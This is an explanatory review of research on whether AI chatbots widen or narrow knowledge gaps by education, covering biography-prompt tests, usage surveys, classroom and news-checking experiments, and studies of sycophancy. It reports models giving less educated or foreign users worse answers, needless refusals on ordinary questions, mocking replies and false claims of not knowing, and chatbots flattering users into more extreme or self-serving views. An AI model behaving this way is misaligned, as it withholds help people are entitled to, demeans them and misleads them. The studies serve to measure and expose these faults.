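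Users can help if they notice when an answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people either learn for themselves or copy an AI system that follows the population's average. Copied knowledge goes out of date, so easy copying brought the population no lasting benefit unless people could reject a failed answer and learn for themselves. This works better for a cooking method or a piece of code than for a political or historical belief, which people can hold for years without discovering it is wrong.

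*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that competition between models could preserve some variety. Competition would help most if companies trained their models on different sources. Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers, so having many companies does not guarantee variety.

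## Worse answers for users who appear less educated

Some models have made more errors for users who appear less educated. Perez and colleagues found this in 2022 when they described users to the models as "very uneducated". But they tested models that the public could not use, on a single set of questions, and did not report how the models answered without any description of the user.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues addressed these gaps in a study they released as a preprint in June 2024 and presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3-8B, which is much smaller than the other two. Newer models have since replaced all three.

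### A biography before each question

The researchers used multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They put a short first-person biography before each question, ran every test four times, and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography.

The biographies in the main test varied the user's education and English proficiency. The more educated users were Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English. The less educated users were Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote in broken English.

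On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for Jimmy and Alexei than when the prompt included no biography. On SciQ, only Claude was clearly worse for both. Llama 3's drop was borderline and limited to Alexei, while GPT-4's was small enough to be due to chance.

Jimmy and Dr Williams differ in much more than schooling. He writes in dialect and likes fishing and fixing cars, while she writes standard English and likes playing the violin and reading about physics. To isolate education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

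| Model and questions | No biography | American, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
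| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Claude was about 2.4 points less accurate for the less educated American than for the educated one on both sets of questions. For the Iranians, the difference was 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ. Llama 3 did much worse on SciQ with any biography. Its accuracy clearly depended on the biography but not consistently on education, since the educated American got worse answers than the less educated one.

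Another experiment compared men and women from the United States, Iran and China. GPT-4 answered 93.1% to 94.1% of the SciQ questions correctly for the less educated users and 95.8% to 96.5% for the educated ones. Claude's accuracy was about 80% for less educated Iranians and 92% for educated ones. These comparisons isolate the effect of education less well, because the researchers adapted the educated biographies from those of real PhD students and wrote the others with GPT-4's help.

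The wording of a biography may matter as much as the user's education. Llama 3 answered 67% of the SciQ questions correctly for the invented educated American in the table, but 89% and 90% for the two based on a real PhD student. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found no systematic difference between real and invented biographies, but more than 20 points is a large gap between profiles of educated Americans. Each group has so few biographies that one odd phrase could produce what looks like an effect of education.

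### Refusals and mockery

The accuracy figures count a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, so some of Claude's losses came from questions it declined to answer. It refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users from outside the United States, compared with 3.61% of questions without a biography. For every 1,000 questions, the refusals were:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
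|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 36 | 2 | 20 |
| American, educated | 33 | under 1 | 12 |
| American, less educated | 30 | under 1 | 16 |
| Foreign, educated | 38 | under 1 | 6 |
| Foreign, less educated | 109 | under 1 | 18 |

Claude refused more often when the user was both foreign and less educated. Less education alone did not have this effect, since less educated Americans got slightly fewer refusals than anyone else.

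Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged Claude's language condescending, patronising or mocking in 43.74% of those to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for educated users and for the other models. If the same share applied to less educated foreign users, they would get about 48 such replies per 1,000 questions. In one reply, Claude wrote "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words" before declining to answer a biology question.

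Claude also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered them for other users. When asked which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, it replied that the question had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music.

### Reading levels in newer models

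Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test with five sets of factual questions. For each question, they generated matching descriptions of people at three reading levels. When the question was where a scientist had studied medicine, the lowest-level reader was a young student who liked learning about famous doctors, and the highest-level reader was a researcher in the scientist's field. They gave these descriptions to Claude Sonnet 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5.

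Across the five sets, Sonnet 3 was on average 3.3 percentage points less accurate for the lowest reading level than for the highest. The difference was 1.7 points for Sonnet 3.5 and close to zero for Haiku 3.5. The drops were larger on some sets. On biomedical research questions, Sonnet 3's accuracy fell from 40.8% for the highest level to 31.0% for the lowest. Sonnet 3.5's largest drop was on expert-level science questions, from 53.8% to 48.5%.

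The comparison with Poole-Dayan's study is loose, because many people with a low reading level are children, and an adult who left school early may read well. Akpinar and colleagues also told the models to act as objective question-answering assistants, which probably reduced the effects. When they tested descriptions of people that had nothing to do with the question, Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions changed by 22% without this instruction and 0.3% with it. Sonnet 3's accuracy changed by 89% without it and 58% with it.

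Models sometimes give better answers to users with less education. On the biomedical questions, Sonnet 3 was right 49.2% of the time for people with little authority on the subject, such as high school students, and 44.6% for senior experts. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how well models predict the side effects of drugs. ChatGPT-4o did worse for highly educated users, and a medical version of Llama 3 was more accurate for people with less education than for postgraduates.

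No published study appears to have repeated Poole-Dayan's test on models released in 2026. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) covers six newer models, including GPT-5.2, but it has each model act as a school counsellor and varies the description of the student. It therefore measures what a model recommends for a student, not how accurately it answers the student's questions.

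### Simpler wording and lost accuracy

A model that chooses simpler words for some users may be helping them, so researchers need to measure accuracy separately from style. For example, "air scatters blue light more than red" and "the sky reflects the sea" are equally simple explanations of why the sky is blue, but only the first is true.

Multiple-choice questions make this easier because the correct option doesn't depend on how the model explains it. Akpinar and colleagues also used a model to judge the style of the answers, and found that people with lower reading levels got simpler language. Sonnet 3.5 also gave these users more examples. Its accuracy on general trivia was almost the same for the lowest reading level (92.5%) as for the highest (92.6%). On expert-level science, its accuracy fell by five points, although simpler language may not have caused the errors.

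An answer can also insult the user and still get full marks for accuracy. In one reply to Alexei, Claude correctly identified a bar graph but wrote in mock broken English and ended with "Hope this help, my friend!"

A false answer misinforms anyone who believes it, while a refusal leaves users no better or worse informed and may prompt them to look elsewhere. But many of Claude's refusals were also misleading, because it claimed not to know things that it told other users.

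### Three possible causes

One possible cause is imitation, as Park and colleagues suspected. If they are right, users like Jimmy should get worse answers mainly on questions that have a popular wrong answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues roughly tested this by splitting TruthfulQA into 437 "adversarial" questions, which target weaknesses in a model's truthfulness, and 380 others. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were significantly less accurate for less educated users only on the adversarial questions, as this explanation predicts. Claude showed no such difference.

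In some replies, Claude seems to imitate the user more directly, speaking as if it were the user. After one biography, it explained that biology "wasn't exactly a priority subject for us country folk". Akpinar and colleagues also saw models take on the identity of the person asking, and suggest that this happens because so many prompts assign the model a role. A model playing an uneducated villager may give the answer a villager would be expected to give, even when it could give the right one.

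Human raters could also have taught models to give worse answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. On its own, this would lead a model to repeat popular errors to everyone. The model would make more errors for less educated users only if its training data also linked those errors to signs of education in the prompt. That could happen if less educated raters wrote their own prompts in a recognisable style and approved mistaken replies. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, and the biography tests did not examine any ratings.

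Safety training better explains Claude's refusals. Claude told some users that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you", but gave others the correct answer to the same question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may encourage a model to withhold information from people it might misinform. This explanation fits the refusals on weapons and drugs, where developers train models to be cautious, better than the refusals on ovulation. It cannot explain GPT-4's lower scores, because GPT-4 almost never refused.

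Models may also refuse more often when a question doesn't seem to fit the user. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a description of an unrelated person changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 cases the model claimed not to know the answer, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. For example, a model that could name the inventor of the hovercraft told a professional swimmer that the question did not relate to his background. A model might likewise refuse a village fisherman's question about cell biology because of his hobbies. But hobbies can't be the whole explanation, since Claude also did worse for less educated users when the paired biographies differed only in education.

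The evidence therefore suggests at least two causes. Imitation is the more plausible cause of wrong answers, and safety training is the more plausible cause of refusals. Researchers could test this by giving the same biographies to one model at several stages of its training. A gap already present after pretraining would support imitation, while one that appeared later would point to preference or safety training.

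### Spelling and grammar as cues

Like the 2022 tests, the biography tests used unrealistic introductions and multiple-choice answers. Alexei and Jimmy are also close to caricatures, because GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies from prompts asking for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles may exaggerate stereotypes. They expect subtler cues to cause the same problem, and cite research showing that models can infer a user's education from writing style and content.

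Spelling and grammar are the most obvious of these cues. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote test questions to imitate beginners in English from eight language backgrounds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 85.7% with the original questions and between 68.8% and 73.7% with the rewritten ones. It scored 80.8% when the original questions had heavy typing errors, and between 64.1% and 68.3% when the rewritten ones did.

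These losses are larger than most of those in the biography tests, and they come from a much newer model. But they don't show that the model gives worse answers because the user seems less educated, since it may have misunderstood the question. The rewriting is supposed to preserve the meaning, yet it lowered the four models' scores by 19 to 22 points on school mathematics problems, where losing a single detail can change the answer. Questions rewritten in the style of French speakers caused the smallest losses in every model, possibly because the rewriting had damaged them less.

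In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) took more care to rule out missing information as the cause of worse answers. They had models rewrite questions and their background passages in the style of 1,200 invented people, some of whom had not finished high school, then used further language-model checks to discard versions that no longer contained the answer. Most styles still led to worse results than standard American English, and some did badly across all ten models tested. The invented people also differed in age, occupation, native language and interests, so the overall result is about unfamiliar writing in general, not education.

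Someone who writes unclear English gets a worse answer whether the model misread the question or adjusted to a stereotype, so the cause may make little difference to users. It matters a great deal to developers, who could address misunderstanding by training on more varied English or having the model check what the user means. Neither step would stop a model from withholding an answer to a question it had understood.

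### Dialect and memory

Dialect can have the opposite effect from a stated identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, on sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts identified the user as Black, Singaporean or white. Others gave no identity but had the instruction written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

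When a prompt said the user was Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less similar to the original Wikipedia text. When the instruction was written in dialect, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia than with standard English. These answers were also more negative, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety training that reacts to explicit mentions of identity but not to the way people write.

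If education works in the same way, telling the model the user's schooling in a test would overstate how often models refuse real users. But Haq and Saldías did not vary education, and similarity to Wikipedia is only a rough measure of accuracy. Their dialect prompts were synthetic, and only the instruction was in dialect.

Dialect may still disadvantage people in other ways. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that filters remove much African American English from training data, and that reward models tend to score text in the dialect lower. That could make models worse at understanding people who speak it, even if the models refuse these speakers less often.

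A chatbot's memory comes closest to the biographies in Poole-Dayan's test, because it can supply personal details along with a question. It would seldom record that someone is uneducated, but it might hold their job, home town and native language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not test memory, but they cite a 2025 study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo in which ChatGPT users entered test questions themselves and the chatbot generally performed worse with personalisation. They note that the study did not examine how this loss varied with the user's background. It is therefore still unknown whether memory leads to worse answers for less educated people.

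Akpinar and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce the risk by removing personal details before a factual question reaches the model, or by training models to ignore those details. They are unsure how well this would work, because companies reveal little about how their chatbots use stored information about users.

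## Whether use of AI widens or narrows gaps in knowledge

Even a model that answered everyone equally well could change the education gap, because people differ in whether they use a chatbot, how they ask their questions and whether they notice a wrong answer. The effect on the gap depends on how many people in each group use AI and how much those users gain:

change in gap = (share of more educated people who use AI × their average gain) − (share of less educated people who use AI × their average gain).

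Suppose 70% of the more educated group and 50% of the less educated group use a chatbot that raises every user's accuracy on a set of questions by 10 points. The group averages rise by 7 and 5 points, so the gap widens by 2. If the less educated users gained 15 points instead, their group's average would rise by 7.5 and the gap would narrow by half a point. A chatbot can also lower a user's accuracy, when the user believes a wrong answer they would otherwise never have seen.

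### Who uses AI

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. It found that 42% of adults used them to search for information and 13% to get news.

More educated people are more likely to use AI, though the figures by education are older and second-hand. According to a 2025 Brookings Institution analysis cited by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, 57% of Americans and 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree had used generative AI for personal purposes. If about 37% of adults have such a degree, the figure for everyone else would be about 51%. In a Pew survey of more than 5,200 American workers, described by the news site Futurism, those who used AI at work were more educated overall than those who didn't, and just over half of the users had a bachelor's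 degree.

People have different reasons for not using chatbots, and some could gain more than others from starting. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 83% of non-users said they weren't interested and 76% didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. More than half (55%) said they didn't know how to use one, and 29% (about 15% of all adults) called this a major reason. Lessons or simpler products might help these people. Those who avoid chatbots out of distrust may lose little if they already have good sources. Only 5% of non-users thought it very likely that they would start within a year.

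### Prompts and replies across countries

A chatbot may also give more to people who write more sophisticated prompts. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations from November 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. They had Claude estimate the years of schooling needed to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the replies. Both averaged 12.2 years.

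The researchers then averaged the estimates for each place. The schooling needed for prompts and the schooling needed for replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Appel and colleagues conclude that people's skill in prompting affects how useful the AI can be, and that countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit.

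A correlation between countries doesn't show that less educated individuals get worse answers. In a hypothetical example, questions about software need 14 years of schooling to understand, questions about household matters need 9, and every reply needs as much schooling as its question. In one country, 80% of conversations are about software, and in another, 20% are. The national averages are then 13 and 10 years for both prompts and replies, a perfect correlation. Yet a professor and a school-leaver who asked the same household question would get the same reply.

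The estimates also describe the text rather than its writer's education. A surgeon's request for a pancake recipe, for example, takes little schooling to understand. Appel and colleagues found that prompts about an occupation's tasks require more schooling when a larger share of its workers have degrees, so the measure has some connection to education. But Claude estimated the schooling for both prompts and replies, so any quirk in how it judges difficulty could make the two look more alike.

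A reply that takes more schooling to understand is also not necessarily more accurate. Appel and colleagues also had Claude judge whether each conversation achieved what the user wanted. On Claude.ai, the success rate was about 70% for tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% for college-level ones. It was 78% for help with everyday life and 61% for software development. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, possibly because people in more educated countries attempt harder tasks. By this measure, people who ask simple questions do slightly better, although simple questions are easier to answer.

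The report's estimates of time saved are a stronger argument for a widening gap. Tasks with prompts at a high school level went about 9 times faster with Claude than without it, and those at a college level about 12 times faster. College-level tasks still had the larger speedup after the researchers adjusted for their lower success rate. If educated people bring more of these tasks to AI, they will save more time. But Claude also estimated the times, and a person can finish a task sooner without learning anything.

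### What experienced users do better

Practice could give early users a growing advantage. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the experienced users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

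Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better through practice, but it also points out that the experienced users chose to join early. Programmers, for example, may have both signed up sooner and given better instructions from the start. The comparison also omits everyone who tried Claude and gave up.

A difference of this size could arise solely because less successful users give up. Suppose 100 people start using Claude on the same day, and half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so the average is 70%. If 25 people from the less successful half leave within six months and everyone else stays, the average among the remaining users is 73.3%, although nobody has improved. To find out whether people learn, researchers would need to follow the same users from their first week, including those who later leave.

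If practice does help, it matters who starts first. According to Anthropic, use of Claude per person has become more even across US states since August 2025. Across countries, it has become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Late starters could catch up if most of the skill comes in the first few months, but they would find it harder if the skill keeps growing with use or depends on knowledge from school and work.

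### Learning Python and game theory with AI

A randomised experiment can show what people would have achieved without AI, which usage records can't. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught a short course to 318 students at Chinese universities. The course was game theory for 237 of them and Python programming for the other 81, and all were new to their subject. In each course, a random two-thirds could use a GPT model while they studied, did an assignment and reviewed. Everyone then took a 20-minute exam without it.

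The researchers read the chat logs to see how students used the AI on the assignment. Of the 158 game theory students who had access, 33 did not use it and 47 mostly copied its answers. The other 78 usually tried a problem before asking, questioned the AI's answer or corrected its mistakes. In Python, 33 of 54 students either did not use the AI or mostly copied from it.

Students who took the more active approaches did better in the exam, while those who copied did little or no better than students without AI. The active students were also more likely to come from a strong academic background. Yi and colleagues sorted students into three levels by their university's ranking, and separately by their score on a test of prior knowledge. In game theory, each step up in university ranking raised the chance of active use by 17 percentage points, and each step up in prior knowledge raised it by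 16.

To see how much of the advantage came from these habits, Yi and colleagues measured the difference in exam scores between one level of background and the next among students with AI, before and after accounting for how those students used AI. The last column below is from a separate comparison with the students who had no AI, and shows the extra points that AI added to scores for each step up in background.

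| Course and background measure | Difference in score per level | After accounting for habits | Share explained by habits | Extra gain from AI per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory, university ranking | 1.77 | 1.52 | 13.7% | 0.13 |
| Game theory, prior knowledge | 1.21 | 0.98 | 18.9% | 0.03 |
| Python, university ranking | 2.24 | 1.55 | 30.5% | 1.13 |
| Python, prior knowledge | 2.75 | 1.88 | 31.7% | 1.05 |

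Habits therefore explain between a seventh and a third of the advantage, which is less than the paper's title implies. In Python, the remaining differences were still more than half their original size. They were no longer statistically significant, and the abstract describes some of the links between background and results as eliminated, but with only 54 students, even a substantial difference can fail a significance test.

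The habits may also be a sign of ability or effort. A student who tries each problem before asking for help would probably do well without AI too. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign the habits at random, so the results can't show that teaching a student to use AI differently would raise that student's score. An experiment could test this by training half of the students who have access to AI to attempt each problem first.

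The last column of the table is the most direct evidence on whether AI widened the gap. All four numbers are positive, meaning that students from stronger backgrounds tended to gain more from AI, but none is statistically significant. Those for game theory are close to zero. Everyone in the experiment was at university, so it compared well-prepared students with less prepared ones, and the results may not carry over to people who left school early.

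### Checking the news with a chatbot

A chatbot can help people reach the right answer without making them better at finding it themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study of this at the MIT Media Lab. Of the 105 adults recruited from the United States and the United Kingdom, 67 completed the study and passed the attention checks.

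Participants did the same exercise at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four weeks. They judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. When people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

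News coverage made the decline sound more lasting than the data show. Conner-Simons (2026), in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, says performance fell 15 points compared with "before the study started". But both scores came from tests that people took just after using the chatbot. Rani and colleagues also tested participants at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot that day. Those scores fell 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

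People may therefore have become tired or less watchful after a long conversation, without losing the skill. The study also had no group that did the same exercise for a month without AI. Such a group might have declined too, from boredom or because the later items happened to be harder.

An earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), found no decline after a single session. Accuracy among its 80 participants rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items. Both experiments suggest that the chatbot helps people while they are using it but teaches them little. The evidence that it does lasting damage is much weaker.

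The way a chatbot helps might change this. In the month-long study, people did somewhat better on their own on fake items when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, even though such questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation. This is only a hint, because testing 21 conversational strategies, as the researchers did, would usually produce about one such result by chance.

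Rani and colleagues report participants' age, gender, country and ethnicity but not their education, so their results can't show whether less educated people depended on the chatbot more. The results do show why researchers should measure the gap between people both when they use a chatbot and when they work alone. Suppose one person judges 50% of headlines correctly alone and another 70%, and both reach 90% with a chatbot. The 20-point gap disappears while they use it and returns in full when they work alone.

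### Jobs in which weaker workers gained most

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps comes from the workplace. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most, so the gap between workers narrowed.

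Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). With an AI assistant suggesting replies during customer chats, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment on stories, the least creative writers also benefited most from AI ideas.

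Later studies have not confirmed this narrowing outside such settings, but they have not clearly reversed it either. Yi and colleagues' estimates suggest larger gains for stronger students, but are too imprecise to show a reversal. Appel and colleagues estimated larger time savings on more demanding work, but they compared different tasks. Noy and Zhang compared people of different ability on the same kind of task, where weaker writers have more room to improve.

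Much of the contrast may be due to differences in what researchers measure. Noy and Zhang judged work that people did with ChatGPT, whereas Yi and colleagues tested students after taking the AI away. Employers and customers often care only about the finished work, so a narrower gap in results is a real benefit. That narrower gap is less useful to a voter who has to judge a politician's claim without help, or to a worker who has to notice the AI's mistakes.

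AI assistance can sometimes also teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence that agents learned from the suggestions and that their English improved, especially if they were based abroad. This differs from the MIT results, perhaps because the agents dealt with similar problems every day and could see which replies worked. People checking unfamiliar headlines rarely get such regular practice.

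These workplace studies also provide little evidence about schooling. Everyone in Noy and Zhang's experiment had a degree, and a new support agent may be as educated as an experienced one. AI could narrow the gaps among people in the same job while widening the gaps between that job and others. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*, Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) argued that AI could make information accessible to more people, for example through translation and simplified summaries. But they thought its benefits at work would probably be uneven, and that in education it might widen the divide in access to technology.

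### Whether education protects people from false or flattering answers

If educated people were better at noticing errors, they would gain more from the same imperfect chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives two users the same answers to 100 questions, 20 of them wrong, and both users believe it whenever they don't notice a mistake. A user who spots half of the errors and finds the right answers elsewhere ends up correct on 90 questions. One who spots a tenth of them and does the same ends up correct on 82, having believed eight more false answers.

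None of the studies in this section gave people with different levels of education the same false or flattering answer. The game theory course comes closest. The AI made enough mistakes there that one group of 24 students mainly corrected them, and students with more prior knowledge were more likely to use AI actively overall. In Python the AI was almost always right, so there were few errors to catch. The news experiment could not test whether people spot errors either, because the researchers had removed the six headlines that the chatbot misjudged, so participants were right to trust it.

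Research on misinformation suggests that education offers some protection, but not much. Rani and colleagues cite studies in which people who learned to recognise faulty arguments became better at spotting fake news. They also cite evidence that repetition makes a false claim seem truer even to people with strong factual knowledge. A history degree may help someone judge a claim about the Roman Empire but not one about a drug's side effects.

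People may also scrutinise AI's work less when it looks finished. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 Claude conversations from January 2026. When Claude produced a document, an app, code or other output of this kind, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Some may have checked the work elsewhere, for instance by running the code. Anthropic did not compare users by education, and it notes that its sample probably leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

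Educated users could even face a harder problem. If replies match the sophistication of prompts, as the country averages suggest, an expert's question will tend to get an expert-sounding answer. Claude was also somewhat less successful on such questions. Educated users' knowledge would help them find mistakes, but the answers they receive might contain more mistakes, and less obvious ones, than other people's.

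A person can know a subject well and still enjoy being told they are right. Knowledge helps people check factual claims, but it helps less when an AI praises their business plan or takes their side in a family argument. Knowledge that protects people against false answers may therefore not protect them against flattery, and researchers would have to test the two separately.

Such a test would recruit people with and without degrees and randomly assign each person to receive accurate, false or flattering AI answers, or to a control group without AI. It would have to be large, because measuring the difference between two equal groups' responses takes about four times as many participants as measuring everyone's average response with the same precision. An experiment that needs 500 people to show that flattery changes minds would need about 2,000 to detect an equally large difference between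 graduates and others.

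## Experiments in which flattering AI hardened people's views

Since 2024, researchers have given people chatbots that agree or disagree with them and measured their views afterwards. Participants who talked to an agreeable chatbot usually ended up surer of themselves than those who talked to a critical one. Few of the experiments show how either group compares with people who never discussed the subject with a chatbot.

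### Biased questions in AI search

An early experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), tested whether people look for agreement when they search by chatting. (A different Sharma led Anthropic's 2023 study.) In the experiment, 115 Americans researched a contested question and wrote a short essay about it. The questions concerned universal health care, student debt and federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some participants used a conventional search engine, while others used a GPT-4 chatbot that summarised what it found, with or without links to its sources. All the systems searched the same balanced set of 47 documents on each topic.

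The researchers scored each person's queries by subtracting the share that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. A supporter of sanctuary cities who asked three questions about their benefits and one about their drawbacks would score 50 points. The average was 1.5 points with the search engine and about 15.6 with the chatbot, and links to sources made no difference. Since people typed only three or four queries each, the chatbot score means that the average person typed about half a query more in favour of their view than against it.

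Search engine users also favoured their own side, but through the articles they clicked on. On average they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not. A score based only on queries excludes these clicks, so it may overstate the difference between the two kinds of search.

In a second experiment, the researchers made the chatbot agree or disagree with the user by changing both its instructions and the documents it searched. They recruited 148 people for these versions and reused the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment as a neutral group. The table gives the averages for both experiments:

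| Measure | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of queries towards own view (points) | 1.5 | 15.6 | 42.9 | 12.3 |
| Tilt of essay towards own view (points) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 51.7 | 15.6 |
| Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with an article on own side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

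The agreeing chatbot had its clearest effect on the questions people asked. This could create a loop in which one-sided answers encourage more one-sided questions. The chatbot had much less effect on people's stated attitudes, which moved about a quarter of a point towards their own side. The difference from the neutral chatbot was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and the comparison was not fully randomised because the neutral group came from an earlier experiment.

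The last row of the table is harder to interpret. After the search, everyone read one new article that supported their view and one that opposed it. Users of the neutral chatbot favoured the supportive article about twice as strongly as search engine users did, although their stated attitudes had not changed. They may have become less open to opposing views, but participants rated these articles only once and the search engine group had only 40 people, so the groups may have differed from the start.

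### Flattery on contested political issues

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested political flattery more directly, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o:

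- A standard chatbot discussed gun control without special instructions.
- A flattering chatbot discussed gun control under instructions to validate the participant's view.
- A disagreeing chatbot had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to others.
- A control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the standard chatbot, and the flattering and disagreeing chatbots each came in two versions, one that presented facts and one that only validated or disagreed.

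Flattering chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Flattery also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Neither the paper's abstract nor Hedrih's account reports a separate result for the standard chatbots. The main finding therefore concerns chatbots that researchers had told to flatter, and applying it directly to ChatGPT as people normally use it would be a mistake.

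People's views can become more extreme without becoming more polarised. Rathje and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who tend to disagree about gun control and abortion. The gap between the parties would have grown if flattery pushed each further towards its own side, but an average rise in extremity does not establish that both moved.

The third experiment separated two parts of flattery, one-sided facts and validation. The facts were the main cause of the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation was the main cause of people's enjoyment. A chatbot that praises a user's opinion without adding arguments may therefore be pleasant to use but have little effect on the opinion. One that supplies only supporting facts could have more influence, even if its tone is neutral and every fact is true.

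### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues studied flattery about people's own behaviour. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several versions of Llama, on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these posts. The third contained more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving a partner, and the models affirmed 47% of them.

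The published paper's headline figure is that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans do, which could mean a relative increase of 49% or a difference of 49 percentage points. Human advisers affirmed the person asking in 39% of cases, so the models' rate would be about 58% on the first reading and 88% on the second. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* words the figure as "49 percent more likely", which most readers would take as a relative increase.

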